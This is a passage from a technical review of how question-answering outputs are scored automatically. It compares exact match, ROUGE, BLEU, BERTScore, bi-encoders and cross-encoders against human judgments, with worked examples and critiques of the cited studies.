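The largest class includes answers with a minor word added or dropped, such as "ordinary citizens" for "citizens" (11.4% of all misses), full sentences that contain the reference (10.1%), and alternative names (9.3%). Some answers differ from the reference only by rounding, such as "about 3.99 degrees" for "3.97 degrees".

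A better comparison of meaning could recover most of the paraphrases and perhaps the differences in detail. It could not accept the Postal Service or the Mestizos, because neither means the same as any of the references. The graders could accept these answers because they were judging whether each answer was true. About a third of the misses came from incomplete references, wrong references or unclear questions, which limits what a better comparison could achieve.

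An old remedy is to store each reference answer as a regular expression, a search pattern with optional or alternative parts, so that one pattern can accept both "1960" and "July 4, 1960". CuratedTREC 2002, a set of 444 questions from a competition held that year, stores its references this way. Kamalloo and colleagues ran seven of their systems on it and again had people grade the answers. The patterns ranked the systems as people did, except for the two versions of InstructGPT, but were still too strict and understated accuracy by 9.9 points on average. They also ranked the best system from the 2002 competition above both versions of InstructGPT, whereas people ranked it below them.

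Some of this success may be due to the choice of questions, since CuratedTREC excludes ambiguous and outdated ones, which cause misses that no pattern can prevent. Someone also has to write a pattern for every question and foresee the forms a correct answer might take.

The containment check that Thakur and colleagues used is a simpler way to allow for full sentences. To test this and other methods, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) graded nearly 25,000 answers by hand in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*. They scored the answers from four language models by containment and those from one older system by exact match. These checks agreed with the human verdict on 80% to 90% of the Natural Questions answers, depending on the system, and on 90% to 92% of the answers to TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. A second human grader agreed with the first on about 96% of the Natural Questions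 answers.

The checks understated every system's accuracy by between 7 and 17 points. The figures show only small differences between the checks' rankings and the human ones, although Wang and colleagues write that the two diverged significantly. On Natural Questions, one of the ten pairs of systems is in the wrong order. The checks gave the older system 59.2% and ChatGPT-3.5 57.9%, while people gave them 68.9% and 73.0%. On TriviaQA, the two rankings are identical.

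### ROUGE as a source of labels

Overlap scores also affect research on hallucination detectors, which estimate, without a reference, how likely an answer is to be wrong. Researchers need to know which answers are wrong to test a detector, and many papers label an answer wrong if its ROUGE-L F1 is below 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) investigates how often these labels are mistaken and how the mistakes affect the detectors' results.

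Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD, without seeing the SQuAD passages. The prompt asked for an answer "as briefly as possible", and the researchers tested it both without examples and with five examples of short answers. They labelled every answer both by ROUGE-L with the 0.3 threshold and by a language-model judge, GPT-4o-mini, which saw the question, the reference and the answer. They counted refusals as wrong.

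To find out which labels to trust, three people graded 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. They agreed closely (kappa = 0.80). Precision here is the share of answers flagged as wrong that people also judged wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the method flagged.

| | ROUGE-L below 0.3 | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.401 | 0.736 |
| Recall | 0.957 | 0.957 |
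| F1 | 0.565 | 0.832 |
| Agreement | 0.142 | 0.723 |
| *Answers flagged as wrong* | *167* | *91* |
| *Flagged, but correct according to people* | *100* | *24* |
| *Wrong according to people, but not flagged* | *3* | *3* |

The paper gives the first four rows of the table but does not define "agreement". The figures are consistent with Cohen's kappa and 70 wrong answers out of 200, and the counts in italics assume both. ROUGE caught nearly all the wrong answers but also rejected 100 of the 130 correct ones. One passage in the paper describes ROUGE as precise but prone to missing hallucinations, the reverse of what the table shows. The abstract correctly reports high recall and very low precision.

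According to an appendix, the researchers deliberately chose answers on which ROUGE and the judge conflicted, to study ROUGE's failures. The counts imply that the two methods conflicted on between 76 and 142 of the 200 answers, and that the judge, not ROUGE, was right in at least 77% of those conflicts. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the judge is more reliable when the two disagree. It does not show how often ROUGE is wrong on ordinary answers, and the precision of 0.401 would probably be higher on a random sample.

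The full set of answers gives a better idea of how much the problem varies, although only the judge graded it. These are the results for NQ-Open:

| Model and prompt | Correct according to ROUGE-L | Correct according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, question only | 7.8% | 39.0% |
| Mistral, five examples | 20.9% | 35.8% |
| Llama, question only | 24.2% | 43.2% |
| Llama, five examples | 28.1% | 29.2% |

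When given only the question, Mistral often gave long answers despite the request to be brief, and ROUGE rejected at least four-fifths of the answers that the judge accepted. When Llama was also given five short examples, ROUGE and the judge accepted almost the same share of its answers. On SQuAD, ROUGE even accepted more than the judge did (22.0% against 18.3%). The totals can match even if ROUGE wrongly accepts some answers and wrongly rejects others, but the pattern suggests that the gap between ROUGE and the judge depends mainly on the form of the answers. This gap also distorts comparisons between models. In the question-only condition, Llama leads Mistral by 16 points under ROUGE but by only 4 under the judge.

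#### Length

The most frequent error in the study was rejecting a correct answer because it was long. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, one model replied, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813". The reference is "1813", so the ROUGE-L F1 is 2/13, or 0.15. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were correct. But the wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and passes.

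The researchers also tried using answer length to detect hallucinations, treating longer answers as more suspicious. For Mistral's question-only answers, this method had an average AUROC of 0.91 across the three datasets when ROUGE supplied the labels and 0.64 when the judge did. ROUGE's labels thus largely reflected answer length. The answers that the judge marked wrong also tended to be longer, so length does help identify wrong answers, but much less than the ROUGE labels suggest.

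A detector that responds to length will therefore look better than it is. Perplexity, which is high when a model gave its own words a low probability, had an AUROC of 0.852 on Mistral's NQ-Open answers with ROUGE labels and 0.584 with the judge's. *The Illusion of Progress* reports this as a 45.9% drop, but that figure divides the difference by the lower score. Divided by the starting score, the drop is about 31%. Perplexity lost about three-quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5. Other scores rose with the judge's labels, including perplexity's on Llama's TriviaQA answers, which went from 0.733 to 0.789, so the bias varies by model and dataset.

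In a further experiment, the researchers duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds words but no information. The AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.964 on NQ-Open after four repetitions, and by about 0.11 on SQuAD and 0.08 on TriviaQA. The paper presents this as proof that repetition can manipulate ROUGE scores, but the figures measure the performance of a detector that the paper does not name. The starting values for NQ-Open and TriviaQA match those for perplexity, but the SQuAD value does not.

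Repetition lowers ROUGE-L F1 when the answer already contains the reference. One copy of the penicillin reference scores 1, two copies score 0.67 and five copies score 0.33. A likelier explanation for the rise is that duplicating sentences makes long answers even longer, so a length-sensitive detector can more easily separate them from short ones.

#### ROUGE and its rivals

The same paper contains a result in ROUGE's favour. The researchers used AUROC, which needs no threshold, to compare the judge's labels with several metrics, including BERTScore, which compares embeddings of individual words; SummaC, which uses an entailment model; and UniEval, a model trained to evaluate text.

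| Metric | Llama, question only | Llama, five examples | Mistral, question only | Mistral, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.878 | 0.921 | 0.825 | 0.878 |
| BERTScore | 0.769 | 0.848 | 0.730 | 0.770 |
| SummaC | 0.782 | 0.776 | 0.778 | 0.795 |
| UniEval | 0.830 | 0.933 | 0.706 | 0.801 |
| BLEU | 0.624 | 0.536 | 0.682 | 0.627 |

ROUGE agreed with the judge more than BERTScore did in all four conditions and scored highest in three. BLEU did worst throughout, as expected, because its formula needs matching runs of up to four words. The labels come from the judge, which makes errors, but there is no obvious reason those errors would favour ROUGE over BERTScore.

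The threshold accounts for much of the apparent conflict between these scores and a precision of 0.401. Against the reference "1928", the full sentence about Fleming's discovery scores 0.29 with the right year and 0 with 1938. ROUGE ranks the correct answer higher, but the 0.3 threshold rejects both. A lower threshold would accept the correct sentence, but also more wrong answers that share a word or two with their references.

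### Cases where overlap scores do well

The strongest evidence in BLEU's favour comes from Chang and colleagues' work on BLEUBERI, a method for training models with BLEU. They compared BLEU scores with users' preferences on 889 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. Random guessing would match the user's choice half the time.

| Method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Always choose the longer answer | 65.1% |
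| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

A reward model is a language model trained on human preferences to predict which answer people will like. The larger reward model agreed with users on 75.6% of pairs according to the paper's introduction, but 77.6% according to the section describing the experiment. With 889 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so BLEU was close to the reward models on either number. A combination of BLEU and a reward model agreed with users more often than either did alone, which suggests that they respond to different qualities.

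Agreement depended on the subject. In a larger sample of about 18,000 pairs, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code. It did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. Chang and colleagues suspect this is because equivalent expressions can look too different.

They also used BLEU as the training reward, which taught models to write answers that overlapped with references. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 44.6 on four benchmarks, compared with 45.9 after training with a reward model. A claim checker also rated its answers as more factual than those of the other trained models on two of three question sets. However, the checker measures whether the statements in an answer have support, so an answer can pass without addressing the question.

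*BenGER* compares overlap scores with expert grades instead of preferences. Its validation set has 45 solutions to 15 German law exam cases. Each case has one solution by a person working without AI, one by a person who could use AI, and one by a language model. Three reviewers graded each solution without knowing who or what had written it. Their average grade had a Pearson correlation of 0.68 with ROUGE, 0.70 with BLEU and 0.72 with METEOR. The benchmark's own judge, GPT-5.4-mini with a detailed marking scheme, reached 0.76.

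These correlations are imprecise because they come from only 45 solutions. A standard 95% interval around 0.68 runs from about 0.48 to 0.81 and overlaps widely with the judge's interval. The reviewers also graded with a marking scheme based on the reference solution, so their grades were likely to track overlap somewhat. Length also contributed to the correlations, which weakened but did not disappear when the researchers controlled for it.

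The researchers considered whether the language-model judge might favour text that resembles the reference. They found that it gave lower grades than the human reviewers did to solutions with high overlap, so such a bias does not explain the high correlations with human grades.

### Why the findings differ

Chang and colleagues measured preference, whereas the studies of short answers measured correctness. Users of Chatbot Arena can prefer an answer for its layout, completeness or language, and all of these can raise its BLEU score against a good reference. A user may also vote for a confident answer without noticing a false date. Chang and colleagues also left out prompts and answers of fewer than ten words, which widens the difference from the short-answer studies. This filter would have excluded the penicillin question, which has five words, and most other questions whose answer is a name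 or a year.

Their test was also easier, because it only used BLEU to choose between two answers to the same question, with the same references for both. The ROUGE labels for hallucination detectors rely on one fixed threshold for every question, whatever the length of the reference. *BenGER* shows that a good correlation does not mean such a threshold will work. Average ROUGE scores for its language models lay between 0.12 and 0.21, so a threshold of 0.3 would have rejected the typical solution even from the best systems. These low scores do not reduce the correlation, which depends only on whether better solutions tend to score higher.

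Answer length matters even without a threshold. Extra words lower ROUGE-L F1, so the answer with more matching words is sure to score higher only if both answers are equally long, and it can score lower if their lengths differ greatly. For short answers, exact match ranked ten systems with a similar style fairly well but failed on InstructGPT, and examples of short answers brought ROUGE's totals close to the judge's. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU agreed with users less often when the references were much longer than the answers. These results all fit the effect of length.

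The quality of the references affected the results in several studies. With references written by a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, BLEU agreed with Chatbot Arena users only 60.9% of the time, less often than simply choosing the longer answer. *BenGER* used expert-written solutions as references, while many of the NQ-Open references were incomplete and a few were wrong. Adding references is not enough when questions are too open, as in ELI5, which has about 12 references per question.

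The remaining condition for overlap scores to agree with human verdicts is that a good answer must use particular terms. A solution to a German exam case has to name the right statutes, define their elements, apply them to the facts and state the result, in a fixed order and largely in standard phrases. A solution that misses an issue also lacks the words that go with it, so overlap roughly measures how much of the case the writer covered. Containment checks and regular expressions work on short answers for a similar reason, since most correct replies to a question about a person include the surname. Correct answers to an open question such as "What causes traffic?" don't have to share particular terms in this way.

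Matching expected terms is less useful when one word decides whether an answer is right. *BenGER* also has 531 short questions on legal principles, each with a yes-or-no decision and a brief explanation. The benchmark's judge graded these answers, but the human reviewers did not. ROUGE's correlation with the judge's grades was 0.25, compared with 0.69 for the language models' solutions to the 15 long cases. The models got between 69% and 83% of the decisions right. An answer with the wrong decision can still cite the right statute and repeat most of the reference's vocabulary, and overlap metrics count the change from "yes" to "no" as a single word.

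## How do BERTScore, bi-encoders and cross-encoders compare meaning?

Overlap metrics compare strings of letters, so they give no credit when an answer uses "found" where the reference has "discovered". BERTScore, bi-encoders and cross-encoders use a trained model that turns text into vectors. They usually start from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or a successor such as RoBERTa. Google trained BERT to predict missing words in sentences, so words that fit the same gaps tend to get similar vectors. BERT splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a vector of several hundred numbers for each. Each vector depends on the rest of the text, so "bank" gets different vectors in "river bank" and "bank loan".

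The usual measure of likeness between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

### BERTScore

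BERTScore keeps the structure of token F1 but replaces exact matches with cosines. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, pair each token with the most similar token in the other text. For a reference of m tokens and a candidate of n tokens:

- recall = the sum, over the reference tokens, of each one's highest cosine with any candidate token, divided by m
- precision = the sum, over the candidate tokens, of each one's highest cosine with any reference token, divided by n
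- F1 = the same combination of precision and recall as in ROUGE-L

Suppose the reference is "Fleming discovered penicillin" and the candidate is "Fleming found penicillin first". With invented cosines, the comparison might look like this:

| | Fleming | found | penicillin | first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleming | **0.95** | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| discovered | 0.45 | **0.80** | 0.55 | **0.50** |
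| penicillin | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.95** | 0.40 |

Recall is (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.90. Precision also includes the extra word, so it is (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.95 + 0.50) / 4 = 0.80. The F1 is 0.85, compared with a token F1 of 0.57. "First" and "found" can both match "discovered" because the method finds each token's best match independently.

In these formulas, word order affects the score only through the vectors, because moving a word changes its context and therefore its vector. Zhang and colleagues tested this on pairs of questions from the website Quora, some of which meant the same thing. On ordinary pairs, BERTScore had an AUROC of 0.76 and ROUGE-L had 0.74. On pairs made by swapping words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", BERTScore fell to 0.69 and ROUGE-L fell to 0.54, close to guessing.

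BERTScore can optionally give more weight to tokens that occur in few of the test's references. Like the frequency weights for overlap metrics, this weighting doesn't account for which rare word the question asked for. It helped only sometimes in translation. For image captions, it raised the correlation between BERTScore recall and human ratings of 12 systems from 0.89 to 0.92. On the same captions, the correlation was only 0.32 for unweighted F1 and slightly negative for precision, so users need to say which of the three scores they report.

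Raw BERTScores also cluster in a narrow range, because even unrelated sentences have fairly high cosines. Zhang and colleagues therefore average the score over a million random sentence pairs to get a baseline b, and rescale:

rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

If the baseline b is 0.85, a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.33 after rescaling. The ranking of answers stays the same, but a threshold chosen for raw scores no longer works. The baseline also differs between models and languages.

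### Bi-encoders

A bi-encoder produces one vector for a whole text. In *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019), the same BERT model, with the same weights, processes each text separately. The system then averages each text's token vectors and scores similarity as the cosine of the angle between the two averages.

This works poorly without further training. Over seven sets of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, averaged BERT vectors had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.55 with the ratings. Averages of GloVe vectors, an older kind that gives each word one fixed vector, reached 0.61. After Reimers and Gurevych trained BERT on labelled pairs, the figure rose to 0.75. They used three kinds of training, depending on the data available:

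- **Labels.** About a million sentence pairs carry the label entailment, contradiction or neutral. A small classifier predicts the label from the two vectors u and v and their entry-by-entry difference |u − v|. Training adjusts both BERT and the classifier, which the developers then discard.
- **Grades.** People have graded each pair for similarity. Training reduces the squared difference between the cosine and the grade, once both are on the same scale.
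- **Triplets.** Each example has an anchor a, a text p that should be close to it and a text n that should be farther away. Training reduces max(|a − p| − |a − n| + 1, 0), which reaches zero once n is farther from a than p is by at least 1.

When Reimers and Gurevych trained on labels, giving the classifier the difference |u − v| as well as u and v raised the correlation with human grades on one dataset from 0.66 to 0.81. They suggest that this term pulls similar pairs together and pushes dissimilar ones apart.

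### Cross-encoders

A cross-encoder takes both texts as a single input, with a marker between them. The important step is attention, the operation by which each layer of BERT updates a token's vector using information from other tokens. In a bi-encoder, "1928" in the reference can draw only on the rest of the reference. In a cross-encoder it can also draw on "1938" in the candidate, and this happens in every one of 12 or 24 layers. A final step turns one vector h, which belongs to a marker at the start of the input, into a score:

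score = w · h + b

Training sets the weights w, the constant b and BERT's own weights so that the scores match human grades. Neither text gets its own vector, so there is nothing to store and reuse.

A cross-encoder should have the greatest advantage on unfamiliar subjects, because it can compare two texts word by word, whereas a bi-encoder has to give each one a suitable vector without access to the other. Reimers and Gurevych found some evidence for this when they trained both kinds of model to rate the similarity of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. When the training data included all three topics, the smaller cross-encoder and bi-encoder had almost equal Spearman correlations, 0.75 and 0.74. On a topic left out of training, the correlations fell to 0.57 and 0.51.

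One drawback of cross-encoders is that the order of the inputs can change the score. A bi-encoder's cosine similarity is the same in either order, and swapping the texts in BERTScore only exchanges precision and recall. *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics* (Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus, 2022) reports that one cross-encoder gave "11" and "eleven" a score of 0.09 in that order and 0.89 in the other. The asymmetry of answer equivalence cannot justify this gap, because "11" and "eleven" can each replace the other.

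*BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) is also a cross-encoder, but it is trained first on millions of artificially altered Wikipedia sentences and then on human ratings of machine translations. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (Lan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) classes metrics trained on human ratings separately from BERTScore, which can use a general language model without further training.

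### What "similar" means in the training data

Many bi-encoders and cross-encoders are trained on the STS Benchmark, a set of 8,628 sentence pairs from captions, news and forums. Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *SemEval-2017 Task 1*. People graded each pair from 0 to 5 for similarity in meaning. For most of the pairs added in 2017, the final grade is the average of five ratings.

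| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Same meaning | "The bird is bathing in the sink" and "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin" |
| 4 | Only minor details differ | "Two boys on a couch are playing video games" and "Two boys are playing a video game" |
| 3 | Something important differs or is missing | "John said he is considered a witness but not a suspect" and "He is not a suspect anymore" |
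| 2 | Some details in common | "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together" |
| 1 | Same topic only | "The woman is playing the violin" and "The young lady enjoys listening to the guitar" |
| 0 | Nothing in common | "The black dog is running through the snow" and "A race car driver is driving his car through the mud" |

This scale only partly suits answer scoring. Grade 3 applies when important information differs or is missing, so the true but incomplete answer "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin" and the version with the false date 1938 could both get a 3 against the full reference. On a scale from 0 to 1, a 3 becomes 0.6, so a model can reproduce the human grades perfectly and still give a false answer a fairly high score.

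The graders also weren't shown a question, so they could not know that the date matters more when answering "Who discovered penicillin, and when?" than when answering "Who discovered penicillin?" The models trained on their grades do not take the question as input either.

Models trained on other data learn a different notion of similarity. Reimers and Gurevych trained one bi-encoder on triplets in which two sentences counted as close if they came from the same section of a Wikipedia article. In one triplet, the close pair is a sentence about Alice Arnold joining a BBC drama company in 1988 and one about the media attention she gained in 2012. These sentences are related, but neither could replace the other as an answer. Cer and colleagues make the same distinction with "night" and "day", which are closely related but not very similar. Cross-encoders trained for web search learn yet another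 relation, whether a passage is relevant to a query.

### What each comparison costs

The computational advantage of bi-encoders, often given as a reason to prefer them, depends on the task. To grade one candidate against one reference, a cross-encoder processes both texts together in one pass. A bi-encoder needs two shorter passes, or one if the reference's vector is already stored. Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* that storing reference vectors can almost halve a bi-encoder's running time.

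The gap widens when a program compares many texts with each other, for example to check whether ten answers sampled from one model agree. A bi-encoder embeds each of the n texts once and then computes cosines, which takes very little time. A cross-encoder needs one pass for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

| Task | Bi-encoder passes | Cross-encoder passes |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate, one reference | 2, or 1 with a stored reference | 1 |
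| One candidate, five references | 6, or 1 with stored references | 5 |
| Ten answers with one another | 10 | 45 |
| 10,000 sentences with one another | 10,000 | 49,995,000 |

Reimers and Gurevych report that the work in the last row takes about 5 seconds with the bi-encoder and 65 hours with the cross-encoder on the same type of graphics processor. Averaging the scores from both input orders, to avoid results like the one for "11" and "eleven", would double the cross-encoder's passes.

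A joint pass also has a longer input. Attention compares every token in the input with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. Two texts of L tokens each need about (2L)² = 4L² comparisons per layer when processed together, but only 2L² when processed separately. The difference hardly matters for short answers.

Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus timed the methods on about 3,600 pairs of short answers, using an ordinary four-core computer. Overlap metrics took about 10 seconds, the bi-encoder 2 minutes, BERTScore 3 minutes and the cross-encoder 10 minutes. The cross-encoder took longer than the bi-encoder partly because it had 24 layers rather than 12. It still took only about a sixth of a second per answer, so a developer who grades each answer against one reference has little reason to reject a cross-encoder for being slow.

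### The Semantic Answer Similarity study

Risch and colleagues, who worked at the company deepset, were the first to compare these methods systematically on answers to questions. They proposed using a cross-encoder trained on the STS Benchmark as a metric, which they called Semantic Answer Similarity (SAS), and tested it on three datasets:

- **SQuAD:** 942 pairs of human answers to the same question, 566 of them with no words in common.
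- **GermanQuAD:** 425 pairs of human answers in German, 137 with no words in common.
- **NQ-open:** 3,658 pairs of a reference and a model's answer, 3,118 with no words in common.

Two of the researchers labelled each SQuAD and GermanQuAD pair as dissimilar ("power steering" and "air conditioning"), roughly similar ("Joseph Priestley" and "Priestley") or equivalent ("UV" and "ultraviolet"). A third settled disagreements. For NQ-open they used existing labels that rated each model answer as definitely incorrect, possibly correct or definitely correct.

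They used token F1 to split the pairs into those with and without shared words, and reported results separately for each group. The table gives Pearson correlations with the human labels.

| Method | SQuAD, none shared | SQuAD, some shared | GermanQuAD, none shared | GermanQuAD, some shared | NQ-open, none shared | NQ-open, some shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
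| BERTScore, general model | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| BERTScore, similarity-trained model | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Bi-encoder | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Cross-encoder | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Second human | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.57 | – | – |

The gains are largest on SQuAD pairs with no shared words, where ROUGE-L has almost nothing to count. The cross-encoder scores 0.56 on these pairs, close to the 0.61 between the two human annotators. It exceeds the human figure on pairs with shared words, but the comparison slightly favours it because the researchers compared the models with the majority label, which is less affected by one person's mistakes than the comparison between two individuals.

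The results are weaker for NQ-open, the only one of the three datasets with answers from models. When the answers shared words, the bi-encoder (0.38) did no better than ROUGE-L (0.40), and BERTScore with a general model did much worse. Only the cross-encoder (0.54) was clearly ahead. For the 85% of pairs whose answers shared no words, even the cross-encoder reached only 0.31.

The labels partly explain this. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus point out that the NQ-open labels record whether an answer is true, not whether it resembles the reference. A similarity model should give a low score to a correct answer that differs in meaning from the reference, which lowers the model's correlation with the labels.

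The choice of models also makes it hard to attribute the cross-encoder's lead to joint reading. The English cross-encoder was based on RoBERTa-large, an English model with 24 layers, while the bi-encoder was a smaller multilingual model with 12. The study therefore could not separate the effect of architecture from those of size and language. Reimers and Gurevych made a closer comparison, using the same base model and training data for both. Their cross-encoder scored 0.883 on the STS Benchmark and their bi-encoder 0.854. With less training data, the two were level.

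Training data made a large difference to BERTScore. On SQuAD pairs with no shared words, switching from a general BERT to a model trained on similarity grades raised its correlation from 0.27 to 0.52. The matching formula stayed the same, but the base model changed along with the training data. *The Illusion of Progress* found that BERTScore agreed with a language-model judge less than ROUGE did, but this does not settle how well a similarity-trained version would perform.

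### The lead that depends on the statistic

Risch and colleagues also calculated Kendall's tau, and on English pairs with no shared words it gives a different order:

| Method | SQuAD, Pearson | SQuAD, tau | NQ-open, Pearson | NQ-open, tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Bi-encoder | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| BERTScore, similarity-trained model | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
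| Cross-encoder | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

The cross-encoder leads on Pearson's correlation but not on tau, and no method beats METEOR on NQ-open. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus found that the cross-encoder also loses its lead under Spearman's correlation. Under Spearman's, however, it and the other two similarity-trained methods score slightly above METEOR on NQ-open (0.20 to 0.23, against 0.15). Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus argue that rank correlations suit this data better because the human labels have only three values and so don't meet the assumptions behind Pearson's.

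The results probably conflict because most of the cross-encoder's scores are close to 0. Swapping the scores of two wrong answers, such as 0.009 and 0.011, hardly changes Pearson's correlation, but it can affect a rank correlation such as tau as much as swapping 0.1 and 0.9. Tau may therefore understate the cross-encoder's value to someone who only wants to separate high scores from low ones. Neither study tests this directly by reporting how many answers each method would grade correctly at a given threshold.

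### Where the cross-encoder goes wrong

Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus examined the NQ-open answers that people had accepted but the cross-encoder had scored below 0.25. Names were the largest source of error. Their examples of the various categories include:

| Difficulty | Reference | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Acronym | "OWN" | "Oprah Winfrey Network" |
| Alias | "Randall Flagg" | "Walter Padick" |
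| Description for a name | "the father of the radio" | "Italian inventor Guglielmo Marconi" |
| Medical term | "shoulder blade" | "scapula" |
| Several correct answers | "Des Moines" | "kansas city" |
| Incomplete reference | "religion" | "freedom of the press" |

A model with more knowledge of names and terms could recognise the first four pairs as equivalent. In the last two, the answers to questions about a Midwestern city and First Amendment rights are correct but don't mean the same as the reference.

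To improve the handling of names, the researchers built a training set of nearly 40,000 pairs of names of American public figures, including aliases. Retraining the bi-encoder on it raised its Spearman correlation on NQ-open pairs with no shared words from 0.21 to 0.25. A similar attempt with numbers, pairing digits with their written forms, brought no significant gain. Numbers did not explain the cross-encoder's low average either, since removing questions with numeric references from NQ-open made its correlations worse.

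After duplicates and vague questions were removed and wrong labels corrected, 3,559 NQ-open pairs remained. On the pairs with shared words, the cross-encoder's Spearman correlation with the human labels was 0.65, compared with 0.46 for ROUGE-L and 0.45 for the bi-encoder. The corrections may exaggerate the cross-encoder's lead, because some came from checking pairs where its score and the human label strongly disagreed. Correcting those labels brought them closer to the cross-encoder's scores, while wrong labels that happened to agree with it stayed in the data.

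### Two comparisons from 2026

Later tests with other models do not show a consistent advantage for cross-encoders. In *Evaluating Cross-Encoders for Semantic Similarity Assessment in Psychological Questionnaires*, Kainz, Labek and Viviani (2026) used responses from 502 people to two personality questionnaires to test whether questions with similar wording receive correlated responses. They compared a cross-encoder with a bi-encoder for three base models. The table shows R², the share of the variation in response correlations that similarity of wording accounts for.

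| Base model | Language of the questions | Cross-encoder | Bi-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | German | 0.004 | 0.277 |
| MiniLM-L6 | English | 0.009 | 0.490 |
| ModernBERT | German | 0.270 | 0.028 |
| ModernBERT | English | 0.276 | 0.414 |
| RoBERTa | German | 0.277 | 0.290 |
| RoBERTa | English | 0.285 | 0.123 |

The cross-encoder is clearly ahead in two of the six comparisons and clearly behind in three. The MiniLM cross-encoder may have failed because it was trained to rank search results rather than grade similarity. Another MiniLM cross-encoder, trained for search in both German and English, reached 0.308 on the German questions. Kainz and colleagues conclude that training matters more than architecture. Their evidence is limited because the analysis rests on 30 combinations of personality traits, and people's responses can be correlated for reasons unrelated to wording. The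 analysis also does not directly measure whether an answer is correct.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to answer scoring. In their benchmark, *NORA*, models propose the next action based on a first-person video, and a program compares their proposals with reference actions. They tested two bi-encoders and two cross-encoders against scores from GPT-5.4. All four ranked the video models in the same order. On individual items, a cross-encoder trained on the STS Benchmark agreed most closely with GPT-5.4's scores. This supports using such a cross-encoder to score single answers, although the comparison was with another model's scores rather than human judgments.

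Li and colleagues also tested what happens when the correct actions are replaced with actions from unrelated videos. The average action score was still 0.22 out of 1, while the systems in the benchmark scored between 0.26 and 0.37. The matching procedure raises this baseline because it compares each action with its most similar counterpart. A user can't tell much from a similarity of 0.3 without knowing what unrelated answers score, which is the same problem that led Zhang and colleagues to rescale BERTScore.

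## Why can a wrong answer score as nearly identical to the right one?

"Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1938" differs from the reference in a single digit. Although BERTScore and the encoders compare meanings instead of strings, they often miss errors of this kind, partly because of how they combine token vectors.

A typical bi-encoder averages the vectors of all the tokens in a text, so the unchanged tokens dilute the effect of a changed one. Suppose, as a simplification, that a text has n tokens whose vectors have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another. Someone then replaces one token with another whose vector has a cosine of c with the old one and is at right angles to the rest. The cosine between the two averages is:

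(n − 1 + c) / n

If the new token is unrelated to the old one, c is 0 and a 20-token text has a cosine of 0.95. A 20-word answer with one wrong word has the same unigram precision. But wrong facts usually resemble the right ones. Different years can appear in the same sentence position, as can different surnames or chemical elements, so their vectors tend to be similar. If c is 0.8, the cosine rises to 0.99. Real token vectors aren't at right angles and they depend on context, so actual scores will differ, but a plausible error should change the average less than an absurd one. BERTScore has a similar weakness, because it can match "1938" with "1928" and every other word with its own copy.

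Training often does little to correct this. Under the STS Benchmark's grades, a sentence with a false date can still score fairly high. Training on triplets pushes unlike texts apart, but it helps only if those texts are hard to distinguish. If they come from different subjects, the model can succeed by recognising the topic. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) argues that embedding similarity depends mainly on topic. "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" are both about the colour of a horse, so they count as similar.

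Most of these models also don't take the question as input, so the near-copy gets the same score whether or not the user asked for the year.

### Negation, numbers and swapped roles

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which negating a long sentence barely changes its embedding. The original sentence has 44 words and says that funding "may be available" for certain university grants. The version that says "may not be available" has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original, higher than the 0.96 for a harmless near-copy that differs in two words. The example covers one sentence and one embedding model, so it shows only that such a result is possible.

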